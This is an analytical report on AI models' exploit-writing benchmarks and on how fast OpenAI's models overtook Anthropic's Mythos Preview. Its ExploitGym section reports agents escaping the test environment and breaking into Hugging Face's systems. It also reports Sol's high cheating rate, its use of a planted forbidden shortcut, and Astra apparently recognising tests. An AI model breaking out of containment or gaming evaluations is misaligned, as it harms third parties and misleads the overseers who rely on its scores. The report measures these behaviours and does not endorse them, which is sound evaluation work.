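These tests used the 869-task version, and each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. In May, the judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags, so a more lenient judge could raise a score considerably. OpenAI's July table includes Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 for ExploitBench but has no ExploitGym score for either.

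### Does extra training count as engineering?

OpenAI has released two versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It described the May version as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The June version scored the 39.5%, and OpenAI calls it "both more permissive and more capable". OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the June version, so outsiders can't tell whether the training included tasks like those in ExploitGym.

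GPT-5.5-Cyber's score of 39.5% is about 355 tasks, 122 more than GPT-5.5 solved in June. Fewer refusals probably explain only part of this. Even if GPT-5.5 declined 36 tasks, as GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.5-Cyber solved all of them, that would leave 86 extra tasks. Different filters could explain some of those, because GPT-5.5-Cyber normally has fewer and OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested both models with the same ones.

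GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, 6.7 higher on SEC-bench Pro and 13.6 higher on ExploitGym. Better exploit writing would produce this pattern, but so would fewer refusals and blocks, since these are most likely when the task is to write a full exploit. CyberGym also had little room left for improvement.

There is a good case for counting this training as engineering. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI says keeps the original's general intelligence. Its June version appeared only about two months after GPT-5.5. Training can also be part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a model may have a skill that it rarely uses when asked. For Anthropic's decision about how long to restrict Mythos Preview, how soon a rival catches up matters much more than whether it does so through training or tooling.

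GPT-5.5-Cyber is arguably a different model from GPT-5.5 because training changes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. An ordinary customer can build a harness for GPT-5.5 and pay for more attempts, but can't turn it into GPT-5.5-Cyber. If all training counted as engineering, any new model could be called a well-engineered old one, and there would be no distinction between a model gap and an engineering gap. The remaining gap would also be a fair comparison only if Mythos Preview had comparable extra training.

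The second case is stronger for the question of whether engineering closes the gap, because an engineering gap is defined by improvements that customers can make themselves. Training that only makes a model more permissive is borderline because it works much like switching off a filter, so the May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber could count as engineering. The June version shouldn't if OpenAI is right that it is more capable.

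The answer would be different for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Attackers could do the extra training themselves, so an estimate of what they could achieve should include it.

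## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: how new models closed the lead

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by releasing new models. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview 80 days after Anthropic's first partners received it, and GPT-6 Astra passed it 67 days later with a perfect score. Better harnesses and bigger budgets contributed, but most of the gain came from the models. The perfect score overstates Astra's ability, since it failed in about 60% of its attempts on V8 flaws too recent for it to have read about.

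### How long the lead lasted

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners | 0 |
| 15 May | Lee and Brumley publish ExploitBench, with Mythos Preview ahead | 38 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | 63 |
| 22 June | OpenAI reports 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber | 76 |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners | 80 |
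| 9 July | OpenAI releases Sol to the public | 93 |
| 1 September | OpenAI reports 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra | 147 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra | 149 |

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. Two weeks later, OpenAI published the scores: 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 47.9% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark tests 16 abilities on each of 41 bugs, for 656 tests in all, so the 0.7-point gap between Sol and Mythos Preview is about five tests, small enough to make "competitive" a fair description.

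By that standard, Mythos Preview led ExploitBench for 80 days. If a lead ends only when a rival is clearly ahead, it led for 147 days, until Astra got a perfect score. Anthropic's best published score at that point was 78%, from Mythos 5, which had been out for 84 days.

On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher than Mythos Preview after 76 days, but OpenAI didn't disclose the test conditions. Sol's July result is easier to compare. Sol solved 24.9% of the 898 tasks, or about 224, in two hours, while Mythos Preview solved 157 in the academic test. Even if the two models solved none of the same tasks, McNemar's test would give 67² ÷ 381 = 11.8, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitGym had probably ended by day 93, although part of the difference may be due to OpenAI using faster servers than the public gets.

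Cheng and colleagues had expected models of Mythos Preview's level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, but Sol was on general release after three months. However, most users can't get exploits from it. OpenAI says Sol's filters block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as its earlier models' filters did. Defenders therefore had more than 93 days, by an unknown margin, before attackers could easily use a model of this level.

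The average score also doesn't show how often Sol achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE). A model could score 94% on ExploitBench by demonstrating the other 15 abilities on every bug without ever achieving ACE. OpenAI's launch announcement gives no ACE count for Sol, so Mythos Preview may still have been ahead at the top tier in July. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, OpenAI found that Sol could identify bugs and build parts of an exploit but did not produce a complete one by itself.

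### Why Sol's ExploitBench score rose from 73.5% to 78.5%

OpenAI's 3 September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. Sol's score is five points higher than in July. OpenAI released an updated Sol in August, but Sol's September score is for the July version, which OpenAI kept in Codex.

So the change came from the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes it to a scoring rule closer to the public leaderboard's and to new internal infrastructure for running the tests. OpenAI doesn't say how large each effect was. Under the September rule, a model earns full credit for a bug if any of five attempts reaches ACE. Otherwise, it earns credit for each distinct ability shown in any of the five attempts.

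In July, Sol trailed Mythos 5 by 4.5 points. In September, under the new rule, Sol scored half a point higher than Mythos 5's old score. This doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Mythos 5, because OpenAI didn't publish a new score for Mythos 5, which might also have gained about five points under the new rule.

### Astra's perfect score

Astra's score of 100% means that it reached ACE on all 41 bugs. Mythos Preview had reached it on 21, with six attempts per bug. OpenAI found that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting it tested.

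The rule that counts the best of five attempts means that a model can get a perfect score without being very reliable. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success on every bug is:

[1 − (1 − p)^5]^41

This equals 50% when p is about 0.56, so a model that failed on 44% of its attempts would get a perfect score half the time. Astra is probably more reliable than that, because it got a perfect score at more than one setting, but the score can't measure how much more.

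OpenAI also suspects that Astra learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task OpenAI describes, Astra received a 2023 V8 flaw and its fix but failed to exploit the flaw. Astra then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to reach ACE.

In this case, Astra used its knowledge of another flaw that was still in the old version of V8, rather than a memorised answer to the task. The grader gave it full credit because it checks whether the model ran its own code, not which flaw it used. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the same exploit. Any old version of V8 contains flaws that people found later, so a model that knows one of them well could use it on several tasks. OpenAI gives only this example, so it's unclear how often this happened.

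Earlier models may have benefited in the same way, which would help explain why Mythos Preview did much better on the older bugs than on the newer ones.

### Twenty flaws from June to August 2026

OpenAI built a second test because training data may have included information about the tasks, a problem called contamination (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The new test has 20 high-severity V8 flaws from 13 stable Chrome releases. The flaws became public between June and August 2026, after the cutoff for Astra's training data. The agent has to exploit the specified flaw to reach ACE in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux.

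| Model | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch announcement, 3 September | 39.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | System card appendix, 22 September | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 300-turn limit | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer limits | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | System card appendix, 22 September | 5.5% |

OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and says the model scored 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits". Astra's 39.0% probably comes from runs with the same limit, since OpenAI describes it as part of the benchmark. If so, the like-for-like gap is 33.5 points. In May, Lee and Brumley argued that the public models lacked reasoning, not turns, but nobody had then tested a higher limit. Extra turns raised Sol's score by six points, closing 18% of the 33.5-point gap.

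OpenAI doesn't explain why Astra scored 39.0% in one document and 31.5% in the other. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 200 attempts, which would be ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws, so Astra may have had 78 successes in one set of runs and 63 in the other. If all the attempts were independent, a difference of at least 15 would occur by chance about one time in nine. But the number of successes varies less when the same flaws are attempted repeatedly, so chance is a less likely explanation than that figure suggests. The reasoning setting or the filters may have differed.

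Twenty flaws is a small sample, but Astra's lead over Sol is too large to be explained by chance in OpenAI's choice of flaws. In the worst case, where each model always succeeds or always fails on a given flaw, the 33.5-point gap would still be about 2.8 standard errors.

The two tests differ in at least three ways besides how much Astra could rely on memory, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% may not measure the share of its score that came from memory.

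The most important difference is in the scoring. The 100% score takes the best of five attempts and includes partial credit, while the 39.0% score appears to be an average over single attempts and counts only ACE. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every flaw, its best-of-five score would be 1 − 0.61^5 = 92%. If it always succeeded on the same eight or so flaws and never on the others, its best-of-five score would still be about 39%. The true figure is between 39% and 92%, and OpenAI has the data to calculate it.

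The choice of bugs also matters. Lee and Brumley took their 41 from a record of bugs that people had exploited, but OpenAI warns that some of the 20 newer ones may not allow ACE. If a third didn't, for example, Astra's success rate on the rest would be 58%. V8's developers also keep adding defences, so the newer versions may be harder to attack.

The new test gives clearer evidence about saturation. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench sets only a lower limit on its ability, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model. ExploitBench also masked much of the difference between OpenAI's own models. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, scored 81.7% on ExploitBench but 5.5% on the newer flaws. Astra's score is about 20% higher than GPT-6 Sol's on ExploitBench and about six times as high on the new test.

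OpenAI published no scores on the new test for Anthropic's or Google's models, so the results don't show whether Astra leads Mythos 5 on flaws absent from both models' training data. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. These can't have come from its training data, so memorization doesn't fully explain its results.

### Sol and Astra on ExploitGym

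OpenAI has published three ExploitGym scores for Sol: 24.9% in two hours and 33.7% in six, both in July, and 30.3% in September. Astra scored 42.4% in September.

The two July scores differ only in the time allowed. Sol's drop from 33.7% to 30.3% is harder to explain because OpenAI had moved to a new version of the benchmark, which has 869 tasks instead of 898. In the new version, the agent can't install software packages and stays offline throughout. OpenAI also replaced the time limit with a cap on tokens, and says Sol and Astra are fast enough that removing the six-hour limit makes little difference.

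The smaller task set can't explain the whole drop. If Sol solved 303 of the original 898 tasks in July, it would have kept at least 274 of the remaining 869 (31.5%) after 29 tasks were removed. In September it solved about 263. If it had solved the removed tasks at its usual rate, it would have kept about 293, which is about 30 more than it solved in September.

The offline rule is a likely reason for the rest. It may have taken away useful tools, and it blocks some ways of cheating. OpenAI says the restrictions help prevent "reward hacking", in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended, and make it harder to break out of the test environment. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

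METR (2026), which tests AI models, found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. This doesn't show that cheating raised Sol's July score, because METR used software tasks rather than exploits, and ExploitGym has a judge to reject shortcuts. But the finding does make the stricter September test the better one to rely on.

Cheating is a less likely explanation for Astra's lead. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra also solved 1.3% of the tasks without cheating, compared with 0.3% for Sol. Astra may have avoided the shortcut partly because it recognised the test. OpenAI found that in other tasks Astra showed signs of recognising a test more often than Sol did.

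Astra's 42.4% can't be compared directly with the 39.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, because the test conditions were different. GPT-5.5's score fell from 25.95% in June to 15.1% in July. If GPT-5.5-Cyber's score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 23%, close to Sol's two-hour score and far below Astra's. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has published a result for GPT-5.5-Cyber under the July or September conditions.

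The 42.4% score also understates Astra's performance. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the benchmark's original flaws probably allow code execution with the usual defences off. If 65% of the flaws in the newer version do, Astra has exploited about two-thirds of the exploitable ones. ExploitGym can still distinguish between models at this level, but another improvement as large as that from Sol to Astra would bring it close to saturation.

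### Was the lead unusually large or short-lived?

Epoch AI's June index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. A model is "ahead of trend" by the number of months the line would take to reach its score.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April version) | about 7 | 3 to 13 |
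| GPT-5.5 | about 3 | 1 to 5 |

The difference between the two is about four months, but GPT-5.5 came out a couple of weeks after Mythos Preview, when the line was slightly higher. Their abilities therefore differed by about three and a half months of normal progress, on the central estimates.

Much of Mythos Preview's high position depends on a few tests, which Epoch AI says are mainly ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK AI Security Institute's attack ranges and SCONE-bench. Epoch AI had to leave out the model's success on the institute's industrial range because the institute hadn't published the average number of steps completed. This omission slightly disadvantages Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also had to assume a maximum attainable score for ExploitGym, but found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

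The index came out before Sol and Astra, but its trend line can be used to predict when OpenAI would catch up. On the central estimate, the trend line would reach Mythos Preview's level in early November 2026. Leading companies usually reach a given level before the trend line because their best models are above it. If OpenAI's next models had been three months ahead of trend, as GPT-5.5 was, OpenAI would have matched Mythos Preview in early August, between the releases of Sol in late June and Astra in early September.

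OpenAI caught up about as fast as the previous year and a half of progress would suggest. It didn't need a special effort to copy Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's lead was unlikely to last a year. The timing is approximate because this comparison uses one or two benchmarks to represent fifteen.

OpenAI caught up partly because Anthropic improved more slowly over the same period. Mythos 5 scored 3.8 points more than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, while Sol scored 25.6 points more than GPT-5.5.

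### Irregular's tests of models from several companies

OpenAI ran almost all the tests of Sol and Astra described so far. Irregular, working with OpenAI, also tested both models in its own environments. The ranking below for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, combines Irregular's September results with the scores Epoch AI collected in June.

| Model | Company | Average success rate |
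|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |

The order is the same as on ExploitBench in the summer, with Sol about level with Mythos Preview and a little behind Mythos 5. Astra is well ahead of all of them. But the version that Irregular used for Sol and Astra has only ten scenarios, each worth ten points, so the 2.2-point gap between Mythos Preview and Sol is not meaningful. It also isn't certain that every model was tested on the same scenarios.

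Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides stronger evidence from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these targets, so the model often has to discover a vulnerability before it can exploit it. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since McNemar's test would give a statistic of at least 52² ÷ 120 = 22.5.

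| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's predictions of difficulty only loosely matched the results. Sol did about as well on Hard challenges as on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the total is more informative than the scores for each level. There are only seven Elite challenges, so two scores of zero are weak evidence about how the models differ.

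FrontierCyber also reduces the effect of a badly chosen harness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports each success rate from the harness that worked best. If Irregular did the same for Astra, the difference between the models is close to a residual gap, because each model ran in the best harness Irregular tried for it.

Sol's advance over GPT-5.5 looks smaller in these tests than on the exploit benchmarks. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found, and that each of Sol's successes cost about the same or slightly more. Irregular didn't think Sol's results marked a new threshold. FrontierCyber often requires a model to find a flaw as well as exploit it, and earlier models were already good at finding them.

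A success with Astra would cost between a little over half and two-thirds as much as one with Sol. It would cost about a third as much if the two models' tokens were priced the same, but Astra's cost 1.7 to 2 times as much as Sol's.

Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own specialists did. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, though the specialists later discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra then spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. OpenAI ran this test at Astra's highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model working together. The targets may also have differed, so we can't be sure that the larger budget explains the different results, but Irregular's result shouldn't be taken as the limit of what Astra can do.

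### How much came from training?

In OpenAI's July results on ExploitBench, Sol closed 25.6 of the 26.3 points between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, or 97% of the gap. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and Sol in the same harness, gave each five attempts per bug and compared them at similar numbers of output tokens, so the new model is the only obvious explanation for the gain.

GPT-5.5 scored at best 41% on Lee and Brumley's leaderboard and 47.9% in OpenAI's version of the test. About a fifth of the rise from 41% to Sol's 73.5% therefore came from OpenAI's set-up, and the rest came from the new model. Mythos Preview also scored higher in OpenAI's table, at 74.2% compared with 69% on the leaderboard, so the set-up narrowed the gap between it and GPT-5.5 by less than two points.

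Budget mattered much more on ExploitGym. In two hours, Sol solved 24.9% of the tasks, 9.8 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Four more hours raised Sol's score by another 8.8 points, to 33.7%. Crediting the new model with the whole difference between GPT-5.5's 15.1% and Sol's 33.7% could overstate its contribution by almost a factor of two. We don't know how much GPT-5.5 would have gained from the extra time.

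For Astra, the most useful comparison is with GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI tested in the same month and on the same benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, September version | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| V8 flaws, June–August | 5.5% | 5.5% | 31.5–39.0% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 challenges) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test in which models try to exploit software similar to what OpenAI uses. All but one of the flaws in that software were previously unknown. OpenAI found no clear improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol's best score on ExploitGym was lower, though it used far fewer tokens. Better testing software should have helped GPT-6 Sol too, so it probably doesn't explain Astra's scores. OpenAI may have tuned the set-up more carefully for Astra, but that is very unlikely to have turned one success into ten.

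Astra used far fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on the newer V8 flaws, so a bigger token budget doesn't explain its results either. But token counts are an imperfect measure of computing, because a larger model does more computation per token. Astra's higher price suggests that it may be a larger model, though OpenAI hasn't published its size.

Repeated attempts also close less of the gap than they seem to. On SRE-Bench, models must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. The programs are private, so Astra can't have memorised them. OpenAI reports scores for one attempt and for the best of four.

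| | One attempt | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Difference | 32.1 | 30.5 |

With four attempts, Sol closed 40% of the gap to Astra's single-attempt score. When both models had four attempts, the gap was 30.5 points, only 5% smaller than with one attempt each. It might not have shrunk at all if Astra's score hadn't been so close to 100%.

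These results suggest that new training accounts for most of the closing of the lead and for nearly all of Astra's advantage over Sol. Training here includes a larger or better base model, practice on security tasks, and facts about old flaws that the model happened to learn. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to separate their effects, but the results on new flaws and private programs show that remembering old flaws explains only part of Astra's improvement.

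### Who is first and second now

On the scores published by the end of September 2026, Astra is first on both benchmarks.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 78% (July) | 28.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not published | 30.4% |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are effectively tied for second place on ExploitGym, 0.1 points apart. GPT-6 Sol ranks second on ExploitBench, but Mythos 5's result comes from July and might rise under the September scoring rule. Among companies, OpenAI is first and Anthropic second.

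Astra leads Mythos 5.1 by 12 points on ExploitGym, or about 104 tasks. The lead is at least five standard errors, so it isn't due to luck, but the test conditions may have favoured Astra. Anthropic limited time and let each model judge its own exploits, while OpenAI limited tokens and used an agent as the judge. Mythos Preview solved 77 more tasks when its time limit rose from two hours to six, so a difference in time limits could account for much of Astra's lead. OpenAI doesn't specify which of Anthropic's time limits Mythos 5.1's 30.4% score comes from.

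Google's position is harder to establish. OpenAI included Gemini 3.8 Flash in its September comparison but had no cybersecurity score for it. In Lee and Brumley's tests in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached ACE, and Google has since released newer models.

Anthropic may also have moved ahead with Mythos 5.2, which scored higher on CyScenarioBench than OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, although the two were tested on different tasks. Without ExploitGym scores for both models under the same conditions, Astra can be ranked first only among the models in the table.

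## How far harnesses and expert help carry weaker models

Most of the narrowing of Mythos Preview's lead came from new models, but people without access to those models can still build better tools or bring in an expert. With about 20 hours of expert guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working Chrome exploit in April 2026, although it had almost always failed at a similar task on its own. Good tooling also lets small, cheap models find some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Engineering does much less to close the gap on complete exploits, partly because stronger models benefit from it too.

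### Two successes against 181

Early in 2026, Opus 4.6 found a series of flaws in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic tested whether the model could also exploit them. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model produced 181 working exploits and came close in 29 more attempts. They don't give the total number of attempts. If it was 250, as in Anthropic's later Firefox tests, the success rate was 72%. Many of the 181 exploits may use the same few flaws, since the model made repeated attempts on one set of bugs.

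The target in both cases was a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox, which separates a browser tab from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox in the real browser.

Opus 4.6 cost about $2,000 per success. If its attempts were independent and all the flaws were equally hard, spending about $2,500 on attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one exploit. Many attackers could afford that. But if both successes came from unusually easy flaws, spending $2,500 on any other flaw might produce no exploit.

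### A Chrome exploit with an expert's help

Mohan Pedhapati, co-founder of the security company Hacktron, spent a week giving Opus 4.6 expert help instead of more attempts, and describes the work in Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026). The target was the chat application Discord's built-in copy of Chrome, which was nine major versions out of date. Opus 4.6 had to run a program of its choice by exploiting flaws that Google had fixed in newer versions, and it eventually launched the calculator.

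Pedhapati calls his role purely operational. He didn't teach the model how to write exploits or explain V8 to it, and he never used the debugger himself. He ended sessions that had stalled, stopped the model from repeating itself and told it to check facts it had guessed. He also set up the software that tested its work and saved its progress between sessions.

But Pedhapati also chose the flaws, which takes expertise. Opus 4.6 used most of its tokens looking for a suitable one, and 27 approaches failed over 22 sessions. He then directed it to a flaw he thought was workable. For the escape from V8's sandbox, he picked a method that another researcher had already disclosed. When the model got stuck on something he didn't understand, he had to learn it before he could help.

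The result goes beyond anything the newer Opus 4.7 did on ExploitBench, where it never escaped V8's sandbox. But the bugs on ExploitBench are fixed in advance, whereas Pedhapati could look for an easy one. Opus 4.6 failed on one flaw that he knew how to exploit and on another that neither of them managed to exploit, and a benchmark would have counted both as failures.

It's also hard to separate Pedhapati's contribution from the model's. He had attacked Discord successfully before, and he estimates that an exploit like this normally takes a person weeks. But he didn't time himself working alone, and he reports only one complete exploit. The experiment shows that an expert with Opus 4.6 can attack outdated software, probably faster than the expert alone. It provides little evidence of what a novice could do with the same model.

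Mythos Preview needed much less help. Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux kernel exploit that it wrote without human intervention in under a day, for under $2,000. They also say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find and exploit a flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The targets differ from Pedhapati's, but token costs were similar, so Mythos Preview mainly saved expert time.

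That saving matters more as the number of exploits grows. At 20 hours each, an expert would need 360 hours, or nine working weeks, to exploit the 18 ExploitBench bugs that Mythos Preview exploited unaided. It would probably take longer, because Pedhapati spent the 20 hours on a flaw chosen partly for being easy. Restricting Mythos Preview would therefore have done little to stop an expert who wanted one exploit, but more to stop a novice or someone who wanted dozens.

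### The same expert with GPT-5.6 Sol

About three months later, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported a similar experiment with Sol Ultra, a configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol that can delegate work to copies of itself.

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome version | 138, nine major versions old | 149, recent |
| Time | One week | Three days |
| Tokens | 2.33 billion | 2.10 billion |
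| Cost | $2,283 | $1,597 |
| Expert's time | About 20 hours | Not stated ("limited nudges") |

Sol Ultra used 10% fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, so extra tokens don't explain why it needed less help. Pedhapati found that Sol Ultra checked its assumptions and usually abandoned a bad approach in time, while Opus 4.6 needed help to recover. The model is the most likely reason for most of the difference, but the target, flaws and harness also changed. Hacktron also announces a partnership with OpenAI on its website, so it has a stake in how OpenAI's models are judged.

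Pedhapati also ran Sol Medium and xAI's Grok 4.5 on the same task. Both got stuck before they could change memory outside V8's sandbox, and he stopped them after about a fifth of Sol Ultra's total tokens. That fraction understates Grok 4.5's effort, since it wrote 5.2 million tokens, compared with Sol Ultra's 6.1 million. Sol Medium wrote only 0.9 million.

If Medium and Ultra are settings of the same model, as their names suggest, the difference between a failure and a complete exploit here would come from engineering and budget. However, Pedhapati reports one run of each and stopped Sol Medium early because it was no longer making progress. It might have recovered with more time or with the nudges that Sol Ultra received.

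He concludes that the harness seems to matter less as models improve, and points out that Mythos Preview led ExploitBench in a plain loop that couldn't delegate work or condense a long conversation. But Sol Ultra relied heavily on both. It started 74 sub-agents, which wrote about two-thirds of the output, and the harness condensed conversations 70 times across the main agent and sub-agents. Older models had mostly used sub-agents for preliminary research, while Sol Ultra gave them whole stages of the exploit to solve. A strong model may therefore need a good harness less than a weak one does, but still gain more from it.

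### AISLE's claim about small open models

In April, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the competitive advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". Fort founded AISLE, whose system uses models from several developers to find and repair software flaws. The company therefore has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Fort published the models' full responses so that others could check them.

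He took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. One of the eight explained it in full, one explained part of it, and another classified the code as robust.

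The set-up made the task far easier than the one Mythos Preview faced. Fort isolated the faulty function, described how it fitted into the system and often added a hint about the kind of error to consider. Mythos Preview had to find the function among thousands of files. Fort acknowledges that his results are therefore an upper limit on what the small models would achieve in an unaided search. He argues that a good harness would also narrow the search before a model analysed a function. That is a reasonable defence of selecting the code in advance, but a harness could hint at the right error only if an earlier step had already flagged that error as a possibility.

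Models that expect to find a flaw may also report one that isn't there. After a reader raised this problem, Fort ran six models three times each on the faulty FreeBSD function and on the repaired one. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code, so a report was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present. At those rates, if one function in 100 were faulty, a report would raise the probability of a flaw from 1% to about 1.5%. GPT-OSS-120b got every run right, so not all small models have this problem.

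In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested whether simple engineering could replace the hand-picked code. His scanner gives a cheap model every file in turn, prompts it to list possible flaws, and has it review its own findings several times. The model can search the code for text but can't run anything.

Three of the models were in both tests. Given the isolated function, they found the FreeBSD flaw in nine of nine runs and raised false alarms on the repaired code in four of nine. Given the scanner and the whole 1,653-line file, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and raised one false alarm in nine. The extra reviews probably removed most of the false alarms, but also some correct detections. The models also had much more code to read, which may explain part of the change.

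Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel. It flagged hundreds of possible flaws, and he reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, unfixed bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All of this work, including the scan of a second operating system, cost under $100 in model usage. But the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier, and some were missed by every model.

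Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest that its advantage in finding flaws was modest. Epoch AI reports that it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in code that curl's developers had already checked with several AI scanners. There may have been few flaws left for any model to find. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this work is that it wastes less of reviewers' time, partly because it can confirm a flaw by writing an exploit for it.

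### Why recognising a flaw isn't exploiting it

An exploit, unlike a description of a flaw, has to work when it runs, and one wrong assumption about how the program uses memory can make it fail. Opus 4.6 often made such assumptions in Pedhapati's first experiment, and he had to keep telling it to test them.

Fort did not give his models that test. He told them which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might use the flaw, and they proposed sensible strategies. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of the models found the same solution, though several suggested alternatives that looked plausible. Nobody tried to turn any of these suggestions into a working exploit.

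Fort doesn't claim that small models can build the exploit by themselves, and he suggests that models like Mythos Preview stand out at inventing ways around this kind of obstacle. He expects tools to narrow the gap further. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 had tools and still reached ACE on at most two of the 41 bugs.

His argument that defenders seldom need a full exploit is stronger. Software maintainers mainly have to find flaws, judge their severity and fix them. A cheap model in a well-designed system may be good enough for that, whichever model leads the exploit benchmarks.

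### Five cheap improvements to one model

The Hacktron experiments changed several things at once. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) kept the starting model fixed, using the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and improved the agent in five ways. The model received no expert advice or help from a stronger model.

| Improvement | What Wei and colleagues did | Needs a target that resets |
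|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Allowed up to 10 tries per task | Yes |
| Longer attempts | Raised the limit from 10 rounds to as many as 30 | No |
| Prompt refinement | Had the model add to the task instructions after each failure | Yes |
| Self-training | Retrained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts | No |
| Workflow refinement | Had the model redesign the agent's procedure | No |

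They compared all five on 36 puzzles from InterCode CTF, which is based on a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% on a single attempt with a limit of 20 rounds. With up to eight hours on one H100, a graphics processor used for AI, the best result was more than 40% higher, which works out to at least 81%, or about eight more puzzles, for less than $36.

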